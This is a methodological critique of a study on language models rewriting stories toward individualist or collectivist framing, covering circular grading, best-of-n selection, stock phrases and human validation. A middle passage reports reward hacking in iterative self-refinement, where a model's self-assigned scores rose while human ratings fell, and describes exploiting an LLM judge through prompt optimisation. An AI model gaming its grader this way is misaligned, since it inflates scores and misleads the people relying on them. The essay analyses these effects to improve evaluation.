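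Some of the paper's other figures fit this calculation less well. For Llama-4's rewrites towards individualism, it reports a 7.63 per cent improvement over the direct request, but the ratio of final scores gives 0.5 per cent. This may be because the researchers calculated a ratio for each story and then averaged the ratios. Suppose the direct rewrites of two stories score 2 and 4, and the guided ones score 4 and 2. Both methods average 3, but the guided scores are twice and half the direct ones. These ratios average 1.25, which makes guided revision look 25 per cent better, though dividing the direct scores by the guided ones would make the direct request look 25 per cent better.

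Percentage gains also depend on a story's starting score. On a scale from 1 to 5, a story that starts at 2 can gain up to 150 per cent, but one that starts at 4 can gain at most 25 per cent. An average of these gains therefore gives a lot of weight to stories with low starting scores.

This matters because GPT-4o had rated 15 of the 28 collectivist stories as neutral or already closer to individualism. If "neutral" means a score of about 3, none of those 15 could gain more than 67 per cent. The other 13 must then have gained at least 132 per cent on average for the overall figure to reach 97.12. So those 13 stories probably account for most of GPT-4o's gain. Changes in points, reported with the starting scores, would be easier to interpret.

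Comparisons between models are even riskier. Patil and colleagues refer to a "diagnosis with GPT-4o" when they discuss the starting scores, which suggests that each model may have rated its own stories. If so, a model that grades generously could appear better at rewriting.

### Is it easier to make a story collectivist?

Patil and colleagues conclude that all the models were better at making stories collectivist than individualist. With the direct request, every model gained more towards collectivism, by 25 to 48 points. With guided revision, Llama-4 also gained 39 points more towards collectivism, but the difference was only 3 points for Grok-4 and 2 for DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o gained slightly more towards individualism.

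The percentages may exaggerate the asymmetry, because the two directions start from different stories with different scores. In the test of how many features to change, the gains are consistent with starting scores of 3 when rewriting towards individualism and 2 when rewriting towards collectivism, with guided revision reaching 5 in both cases. Guided revision's final score was also 25 per cent higher than the direct request's in each direction.

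If this reading is right, the direct request ended at 4 in both directions. Its gain was 100 per cent towards collectivism but only 33 per cent towards individualism because the stories started at different scores. A story that already scores as neutral on the survey can't become much more individualist on this scale.

There could still be a real difference. Patil and colleagues cite earlier research that found DeepSeek's output more collectivist than that of other models, which fits DeepSeek's strong rewrites toward collectivism when asked directly. To test this, researchers would need stories with matching starting scores and a neutral rewrite of each one.

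### The survey as guide and grader

Guided revision scores higher than the direct request, but this may not mean it is better, because the survey that produced the scores is also part of the method. The program uses the survey answers to choose passages to revise, then keeps the version with the highest median, and the researchers report that same median as the result. The direct request gets only one attempt, and the survey is used only to score it.

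Keeping the best version would raise the average even if the guidance were useless. Suppose a story starts at 2 and every rewrite has an equal chance of scoring 3 or 4. A single attempt averages 3.5, a gain of 75 per cent. The best of three independent attempts scores 4 seven times out of eight, so it averages 3.875, a gain of about 94 per cent. This example deliberately resembles GPT-4o's gains towards collectivism (75 and 95 per cent) to show that selection alone could produce a lead of that size. In the study, each pass built on the last, so the real effect of selection could be smaller or larger.

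The overlap between guide and grader would be more serious if the rewriting prompt included the survey questions, but the published version doesn't.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people agree with a model's scores when it guides and grades its own revisions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 college application essays five times, following comments and scores from a second copy of the same model. People with a background in the humanities rated the essays by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the second copy's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell. Both kept improving only on grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising by the end.

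This experiment supports Patil and colleagues in one respect, because the ratings from a GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay on its own, without the conversation that produced it, stayed close to the human ratings. The narrative survey also seems to rate each version separately. However, the separate essay judge did not influence the revisions, whereas the survey guides the narrative revisions and picks the final version.

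Scoring the texts with a different judge would show whether the gains depend on the judge that guided the revision. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one LLM judge's feedback to improve the prompts that models received for Swiss law exam questions. Marks from a second judge rose in all eight cases, by 1 to 12 percentage points.

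The size of the gain varied a lot between judges. For one model, prompts based on DeepSeek-V3's feedback raised DeepSeek-V3's own marks by 2.8 points but Qwen3-32B's by only 1. For another, prompts based on Qwen3-32B's feedback raised DeepSeek-V3's marks by 12 points, twice as much as prompts based on DeepSeek-V3's own feedback did. Guided revision might therefore keep its lead under a separate grader, but nobody can tell from the present scores how large it would be. Two models can also share a bias, so human ratings matter too, but Patil and colleagues don't report any.

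When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote text towards collectivism, guided revision scored lower than a single direct request, even with several passes and a choice of versions. This is evidence that the scoring didn't guarantee that guided revision would score higher.

### What the direct request lacked

The direct request had one attempt, while guided revision can make a dozen rewriting calls for one story. Extra attempts can help a lot in rewriting. In the steerability experiment by Chang and colleagues, picking the best of four attempts let a small model beat much larger ones and also reduced side effects.

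*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested three small Qwen models on school and competition mathematics questions, comparing methods at the same total amount of generated text, including any self-criticism. No method based on planning, self-criticism or debate reliably beat asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Even for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, criticising and rewriting an answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

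This result may not apply to stories, because several rewrites of a story have no most common answer. A person or a model has to choose the best rewrite, and could choose badly.

The direct request also left the model to decide what "individualistic" meant, although the researchers had 20 questions that spelled it out. Including these questions in the request might produce larger shifts, but the rewrites might also be less consistent with the original meaning. In *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models rewrote chatbot answers to match target levels of Schwartz's ten values, and an automatic measure scored how far the original and the rewrite implied each other. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.84 with a simple instruction, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.49 with a detailed prompt that defined the values. The difference between the models may explain part of this gap, but *VISA* reports that consistency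 generally fell sharply with the more elaborate prompts.

The best argument for the one-sentence baseline is that it resembles what people type. Someone who wants a more collectivist folk tale probably won't write out 20 questions or ask for a dozen versions. For that person, the study shows whether guided revision gives a higher-scoring story than a plain request. It doesn't show that the diagnosis and the rules are worth building, because a much simpler program that sent the plain request several times and kept the best version might do just as well.

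### Fidelity by copying

Only guided revision included an instruction to leave the rest of the story unchanged, which keeps the word-based divergence low. Divergence rises approximately in line with the share of new words. As a rough estimate, if the direct request reworded the whole story and guided revision reworded 32 per cent of it just as heavily, guided revision's divergence would be about two-thirds lower. Patil and colleagues report smaller reductions for GPT-4o and Llama-4, between 36 and 49 per cent. In practice the direct request also left some sentences unchanged, which would reduce the expected gap. Still, these figures give no reason to think that guided revision was more careful in the passages it rewrote.

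Pauli and colleagues describe an extreme case of this problem raised by earlier critics: a program could do well on the usual measures by putting a few words in the target style in front of an unchanged sentence. For the harbour story, it might add "A tale of one woman's determination" and copy the rest. Pauli and colleagues' own test was deliberately difficult. In its part on positive and negative sentiment, shared wording, as measured by BLEU, had a correlation of −0.82 with human ratings of content.

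The guided stories usually scored higher on orientation with fewer words changed, even though the program chose the final version by the survey score alone, not by fidelity. A method that only pushed harder towards the target would probably have changed more of the text. This is good evidence that choosing passages reduces how much rewriting is needed, but not that it preserves the story's important events.

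### Does guidance help in other tasks?

Other research makes it plausible that the guidance itself contributed to the higher scores. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had models revise ideas, code and mathematical answers over 12 turns. After the first few turns, vague requests for improvement often stopped helping or made the answers less correct. Targeted requests reliably changed the quality they were aimed at, such as the novelty of an idea or the readability of code.

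*CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison much closer to the one needed for narrative shift. The aim was to make AI-written stories read more like human ones. A trained model estimated 304 features of each story's style and narrative, and a search then selected up to five changes that would make the features more typical of human writing. An editing model followed these as written instructions to rewrite the whole story, keeping its premise, main characters, major events and approximate length.

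Yang and colleagues compared targeted instructions with a generic rewriting request and with the same number of randomly chosen instructions. The targeted instructions beat both controls with different editing models and in a human study. The comparison with random instructions shows that the choice of instructions mattered, not just the presence of specific advice. The goal was human-like writing, but the same design would work for changing values.

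### A fairer experiment

A fairer test would give every method the same list of facts to preserve, and compare six versions of each story:

| Version | How the model produces it | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewrite | A request to rewrite the story, with no value named | The effect of rewriting alone |
| Plain request | One sentence and one attempt | What a typical user would get |
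| Repeated request | The same sentence, with as much computation as guided revision | The effect of extra attempts |
| Informed request | The sentence and the survey questions, with the same computation | The effect of defining the target |
| Random revision | Repeated rewriting of randomly chosen passages | The effect of working passage by passage |
| Guided revision | Repeated rewriting of passages chosen by the rules | The effect of the diagnosis |

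To match the two methods' computation, researchers could follow Mirzaei and count everything the models write, including the survey answers. If guided revision writes out a story 12 times, the direct request should get at least 12 attempts. Researchers could use the survey to pick each method's best attempt, but they shouldn't also use it for the final grade, because picking the best of 12 would inflate the survey scores even more than picking the best of three.

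The final grade should come from a model and questions that were not used in the revisions. For example, ten of the survey's question pairs could guide the revisions and the other ten could be used to grade them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of research on making content more visible in AI-generated answers, warns that circularity is most likely when the same model writes the rewrite and the response and scores them. It recommends using judges from a separate model family, hiding the experimental condition from them, randomizing the order of the texts, and checking the scores against a human sample.

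*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories for five African communities, offers a partial model for this. Five models that had not generated any of the stories rated each story three times, and representatives of the communities used the same rubric.

Human readers are particularly important if the stories are in English. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings of stories' cultural relevance had an average correlation of about 0.8 with human ratings for stories in the native languages of Egypt, China and Indonesia, but only about 0.4 for stories in English. The correlations could be higher or lower for value framing, since individualism is different from cultural relevance.

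Several readers should rate each version for individualism, collectivism and coherence without knowing which method produced it. As in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, no reader should see more than one version of the same story. The researchers should start with equal numbers of individualist and collectivist stories and include only those whose orientation readers agree on. They should compare the methods story by story and report the differences in points, with confidence intervals.

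If readers found that guided revision shifted the stories further than the informed request did, and it kept as many of the listed facts, it could fairly be called the better method. If the repeated request did as well as guided revision, the original result would more likely be due to extra attempts. If random revision matched guided revision, the benefit would come from working on one passage at a time, and the rules would be unnecessary.

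The experiment should also use current models, since all four in the study are older. GPT-4o, the oldest, produced the weakest direct rewrites towards individualism and had the largest lead for guided revision over the direct request. Newer models may need less help to identify a phrase such as "only when all hands dig", which would narrow the gap. They may also follow guidance better, which could widen it.

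## Whether a changed score shows a change of cultural framing

Suppose guided revision still produced the highest scores after researchers had removed the circular grading and given every method the same number of attempts. They would then know which method moves the survey score furthest. To conclude that it also changes a story's cultural framing, they would have to show three more things:

1. The survey measures one real dimension, so a single number can sum up its 20 features.
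2. A story with a high score resembles what people in individualist or collectivist cultures tell and value.
3. Readers notice the difference.

A rewrite can fail on any of these. For example, it might score as strongly collectivist but strike Korean or Kenyan readers as an outsider's idea of village life.

### Do the survey's features belong together?

The survey combines questions about self-construal with questions about duty, family lineage and inequality. Patil and colleagues take the median of the 20 ratings for each orientation. This makes sense if a story that is collectivist in one respect is usually collectivist in the others, but they don't report whether the ratings were correlated.

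People, at least, don't always fit this pattern. Psychologists have often assumed that collectivist societies encourage interdependent selves, mostly because they have compared Western countries with "Confucian" East Asia (including China, Japan and South Korea). Krys, Vignoles and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the “Cultural Binary”*, found that 81 per cent of the places covered by articles on self-construal were in these two regions and 3 per cent were in Latin America. They then combined four large international projects that included Latin American countries.

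Three of the projects used a questionnaire that measures independence and interdependence separately. Latin American samples scored higher on independence than both Confucian samples (d > 2.2) and Western ones (d > 1.4), where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation. These values are very large, apparently because they compare the averages of whole samples, which vary much less than individuals do. They don't imply equally large differences between individuals. The Latin American and Confucian samples did not differ significantly on interdependence, so Latin Americans hadn't simply rated everything higher.

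The fourth project split self-construal into seven contrasts and used adults instead of students:

| Part of life | Independent | Interdependent | Latin American samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining yourself | Difference | Similarity | More independent than Confucian samples |
| Experiencing yourself | Self-containment | Connection | No significant difference between the regions |
| Making decisions | Self-direction | Receptiveness to influence | The most receptive of the three regions |
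| Looking after yourself | Self-reliance | Dependence on others | More independent than Confucian samples |
| Moving between situations | Consistency | Variability | More independent than both other regions |
| Communicating | Self-expression | Harmony | More independent than Confucian samples |
| Dealing with conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others | More independent than both other regions |

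Yet the same Latin American societies emphasize collectivist values at least as strongly as the Confucian ones do. Krys and colleagues suggest several reasons for this combination. Latin American farming relies more on herding, which lets people move around, and less on rice, which ties them to one place. People there can also more easily choose and leave relationships. Many Latin American societies have an "honour" culture, in which people compete with rough equals and gain respect by showing toughness and individuality. In the "face" cultures of East Asia, people are more likely to gain respect by showing humility within a settled hierarchy. These explanations are still hypotheses because the researchers looked for them after seeing the results, but the results themselves appeared in all four projects.

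Stories can combine the same traits. Suppose Ines, from the harbour story, is a proud woman who is unlike anyone else in the village and never softens her manner to please people. She keeps the fire going because her brothers are at sea and the family's good name depends on it. A judge might give the story 5 on ten of the individualist questions and 1 on the other ten, with the opposite pattern on the collectivist questions. Both medians would be 3. A bland story rated 3 on every question would get the same scores, although hardly any reader would think the two stories had similar values.

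This could help explain why GPT-4o rated 15 of the 28 collectivist stories as neutral or individualist. The collection included stories from Latin American and African traditions. Krys and colleagues describe research that found that Latin American, Arab and African societies strongly emphasize pride, dignity and a stable self. A tale from one of these traditions could have an unbending hero and still put the family first. Patil and colleagues don't say which stories received the unexpected ratings, so this is only a possibility.

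### The case for a single dimension

The best defence of a single dimension is that researchers keep finding it when they compare countries. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues refined Hofstede's concept and built a new index for 102 countries and territories. The *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for “Individualism-Collectivism”* report correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 between five measures of individualism or closely related values across 37 countries. Different research teams built these measures from different questions, so this much agreement is unlikely to be an accident.

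Hofstede's original scores correlate with the other four measures at 0.70 to 0.79, while those four correlate with each other at 0.81 to 0.92. Komisarof and Akaliyski report in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that the consultancy associated with Hofstede's work updated its scores in 2023 because of growing concerns about them. The choice of measure can matter a lot for a particular country, as the choice of survey questions did for Japan in the advice audit.

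Vivian Vignoles co-wrote both the article on Latin America and the defence of the dimension, and the two are compatible. Krys and colleagues accept that countries differ in how collectivist their values are, but object to assuming that people with collectivist values also have interdependent selves. Countries may therefore differ along a single dimension of values, but a survey that mixes values with self-construal doesn't necessarily measure that dimension.

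The story survey also differs from the new index in what it counts as individualist. One part of the index treats "equal" trust in people, as opposed to trust based on group membership, as individualist, while the survey treats an emphasis on equality as a sign of collectivism. Equality probably means treating outsiders like insiders in the index, and sharing wealth and status in the survey. A story about a village that shares everything and welcomes strangers would therefore be collectivist on the survey's equality question but closer to individualism on the index's trust scale.

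### Why agreement between countries doesn't validate a story's score

Two features can match perfectly across countries without going together in individual stories. Suppose a judge rates two stories from each of three countries on whether the hero decides alone and whether the story celebrates the hero's uniqueness. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the rating for deciding alone and the second is the rating for uniqueness:

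| Country | One story | Another story | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

The two features have a correlation of 1 across the country averages, so a researcher comparing countries would see a single dimension. Within each country, though, the story rated higher on one feature is rated lower on the other, and the correlation across all six stories is −0.2. Averaging the two ratings would give each country a sensible score but hide how its stories differ.

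The national measures also come from people answering questions about themselves and their societies, while in the story survey a model answers questions about a text. Even perfect agreement between the national measures wouldn't show that GPT-4o can recognise a collectivist folk tale. Researchers could check the survey more directly by rating a few hundred varied stories and calculating how strongly the 20 features correlate. If the features formed separate groups, such as who acts, what people owe each other and how characters see themselves, the survey should report a score for each group. A user could then ask for a rewrite with more family duty that keeps the heroine as outspoken as before.

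### Can a rewrite score high by using stock phrases?

The guided version of the match girl story uses some abstract language. Through the wall, the girl sees a community "intertwined in a tapestry of shared stories", whose faces glow with the joy of "collective unity and mutual support". One survey question is whether a story emphasizes "group solidarity, communal responsibility, or collective welfare". A judge could answer yes based on the narrator's vocabulary alone, even if no character helped another.

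One could do the same to the harbour story by adding the sentence "In that moment of collective unity, the families discovered the strength of their shared values." This sentence is relevant to the questions about moral virtues, the group's discovery of its strengths and the emotional payoff, although it doesn't change what anyone in the story does. Individualism has its own stock phrases, such as the farmer's "drive and ambition", which American readers may associate more with job applications than with farmers.

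Patil and colleagues respond that because their program learns its rules from real stories, the rewrites stay in line with the target corpus instead of simply maximizing the ratings. However, the program's only information about the corpus comes from the survey, so its rules can't distinguish a folk tale from a string of slogans if both get the same 20 ratings. The program also returns the version with the highest median, even if real stories from the target group usually score lower.

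The rewrites seem to have overshot. In the test of how many features to change, collectivist rewrites reached the maximum score of 5, yet GPT-4o rated fewer than half of the real collectivist stories as collectivist at all. If those ratings are right, the rewrites were more collectivist than most of the stories they were supposed to resemble. A text pushed this far can become a caricature in which every character cooperates and every scene ends in harmony, whereas real collectivist stories can include selfish brothers and villages that quarrel.

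Researchers could test how much slogans affect the score by making two edits. They could add a few slogans to a story without changing the events, the characters' motives or who gets credit, and see how far the score rises. They could also delete the slogans from a high-scoring rewrite and see how much of its score remains. If the slogans account for most of the change, the score is measuring vocabulary rather than cultural framing.

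### Asking members of the culture

These edits can expose a weak score, but they can't show that a story would seem authentic to people from a particular culture. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) developed a way to ask them. They first had 24 people mark whatever seemed wrong in stories that GPT-4 had written about their home regions, mostly in India. They used the comments to define seven types of misrepresentation, including factual errors, unlikely scenarios, oversimplification and clichés.

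Clichés are the closest to stock phrases, since they can be true. One participant pointed out a meal that combined several of the dishes most associated with Amritsar, which people there don't usually eat together. Others questioned how often South Indian characters drank filter coffee or smelled jasmine, and one said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

Next, 108 annotators from 71 places in India each read five stories about their own region, each written by one of six selected models. They highlighted each misrepresentation, chose its type and explained the problem, then rated how relatable the story was. They found misrepresentations in 88 per cent of the 540 stories, averaging 5.42 per story. Spelling mistakes and plot holes counted as misrepresentations, so 88 per cent isn't the share of stories that misrepresented values. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,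 are now old, and the study had no stories by Indian writers for comparison.

Three other results are useful for judging value framing:

- Stories with more misrepresentations were less relatable, but the correlation was only −0.27. A story with no errors may still feel foreign.
- Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, but its stories also had the fewest references to specific foods, rituals and other cultural items. Counting errors alone would therefore favour vague stories. A rewrite about "the community" could pass because nothing in it is specific enough to be wrong.
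- Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into quiz questions, and the models answered about 77 per cent of the English ones correctly. They often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in their stories. Similarly, a model that can answer questions about collectivism won't necessarily write a convincing collectivist story.

The method could work for values as well as food and festivals. One of the prompts already asked for a story about a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. Researchers could test a narrative shift by mixing rewrites with local stories of the same type and length, without telling readers from the target culture which is which. Readers would highlight passages where a character acts for a reason that people in their culture would find odd, or where the narrator praises something they would take for granted. They would also guess whether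 the writer came from their culture. If they picked out the rewrites easily, a high collectivism score would not be evidence of cultural resemblance.

Each story would need several readers. In *TALES*, annotators received stories made for them individually, so the results can't show how often two people from the same town would agree. Even trained experts disagreed about collectivism in the Ottoman court records.

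Before recruiting readers, though, researchers would have to choose a culture, because the instruction "more collectivistic" doesn't name one. A version of the match girl story that seems natural in Seoul may seem strange in Lagos. Patil and colleagues list adapting stories for a specific cultural audience as future work. Until that is done, their score could at most show a shift towards collectivism in general, which may not match the stories of any actual community.

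### The Sumerian warrior story

Psychologists have tested how readers respond to a change of value framing since 1991, when David Trafimow, Harry Triandis and Sharon Goto wrote two versions of a story set in ancient Sumer. In the story, a ruler called Sostoras has to send soldiers to help his king in a war, and he chooses a man named Tiglath to command them.

In the individualist version, Sostoras chooses Tiglath because he is a talented general. Appointing him will increase Sostoras's prestige and strengthen his hold on his lands, and the king may reward Sostoras. In the collectivist version, he chooses Tiglath because he is a member of the family. The appointment shows Sostoras's loyalty to his relatives, secures their loyalty to him, and increases the family's power and prestige. In the version that Wu (2021) used for a replication, the general considers the benefits to his "jiā zú", a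 Chinese term for family or clan.

This is close to an ideal narrative shift because only the reasons change. It would pass any checklist of fixed facts that didn't include motives.

Participants read one version of the story and then judged its main character, so they had no obvious reason to think the story was meant to influence them. They then did a seemingly unrelated task, such as describing themselves or rating values. Psychologists call this method priming. In *“I” Value Freedom, but “We” Value Relationships*, an early set of experiments from 1999, European Americans primed with interdependence moved towards more collectivist values, and a matching change in how they saw themselves accounted for the shift.

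Oyserman and Lee (2008), in *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, combined 67 studies that had primed both individualism and collectivism in various ways, with 6,240 participants in total. The table shows the average differences between the two primed groups. A positive number means a difference in the predicted direction.

| Prime and outcome | Number of studies | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
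| All primes, all outcomes | 67 | 0.34 |
| Warrior story, all outcomes | 12 | 0.45 |
| Warrior story, values | 2 | 0.68 |
| Warrior story, relationships with others | 2 | 0.61 |
| Warrior story, ways of thinking | 3 | 0.47 |
| Warrior story, self-description | 6 | 0.37 |
| Language of the task, all outcomes | 10 | 0.10 |

An effect of 0.45 is moderate. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the family version would give the more collectivist response about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect. The story also had a larger effect than the language of the task, which hardly changed bilingual people's answers.

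The true effects are probably smaller. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and when Oyserman and Lee corrected for this, the overall effect fell by half, from 0.34 to 0.17. If the warrior story's effect fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.22, and the 62 per cent would become 56. The largest figure in the table, for values, comes from only two studies. All but five of the 67 studies used only undergraduates, and the analysis predates the wave of failed replications in social psychology.

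### What the story changes in its readers

The priming studies are indirect evidence that readers notice a change of framing, because they measured readers' own values and self-descriptions, not which values readers thought the story presented as admirable. A reader could recognise that the second Sostoras puts his family first without being moved by it, or become slightly more family-minded without being able to say why. Still, it is hard to see how the two versions could affect people differently if nobody took in the reasons for the choice.

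It is also unclear whether the story moves readers along the dimension that separates cultures. Yang and Vignoles (2020), in *Self-construal priming reconsidered*, gave 118 British and 178 Chinese participants either the warrior story or another common priming task, in which people think about either what makes them different from their family and friends or what they have in common with them. The researchers then measured seven aspects of independence and interdependence.

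The warrior story had a similar pattern of effects in both countries, which is encouraging for reframing stories for different audiences. But the two tasks affected different combinations of the seven aspects, and neither closely reproduced the existing differences between the British and Chinese participants. So reading the talent version may make a Chinese student more independent in some respects, but it doesn't make her see herself as a British student does. Yang and Vignoles recommend designing primes that target specific aspects. The same advice would suit rewriting, because "make her speak her mind" is a clearer instruction than "make it individualistic".

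The warrior story would also be an easy way to test the diagnostic survey. The two versions differ directly on the question about talent and lineage, and probably on those about duty, family expectations and what guides the characters' actions. They are the same on several others, since one man makes the decision in both. Suppose five collectivism ratings rise from 1 to 5 between the versions and the other fifteen stay at 2. The median is 2 both times, so it would not show a change that seems to affect readers. Slogans about unity could also raise the score without affecting readers.

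### Conversations that shift people's values

More recent evidence shows that language models can affect people's value priorities, though not through stories. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each one, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values.

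For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants first discussed the problem with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to about ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The conversations moved people's priorities towards "personal focus", which combines openness to change with self-enhancement (achievement and power), and away from "social focus", which combines tradition and security with concern for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51) compared with the group that only read. Most of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model.

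Reading a reframed story differs from having these conversations. The participants talked, answered questions and applied what they had discussed to a decision, all of which could make certain values more prominent. They also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, so some of the effect may come from extra thinking time. Nobody designed the conversations to be individualist, whereas a story is reframed deliberately. Personal focus also isn't quite the same as individualism, since its opposite includes concern for all people as well as loyalty to a group.

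The group that only read most resembles a story's audience, and its values changed much less. This doesn't show that reading has no effect, because the summary restated considerations already in the dilemma and wasn't written to favour either side. To study stories, Rahman and colleagues' design would need readers of an individualist version, a collectivist version and a neutral rewrite, all answering the same values questionnaire before reading, immediately after and one task later. It would also need to ask readers which values the story presents as admirable, to tell whether they adopted those values or only noticed them.

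The experiment also suggests that rewrites are better judged by readers who haven't discussed the story with a chatbot. An editor who has just spent ten minutes doing so may give more weight than usual to personal achievement, and could judge the story's values differently as a result.
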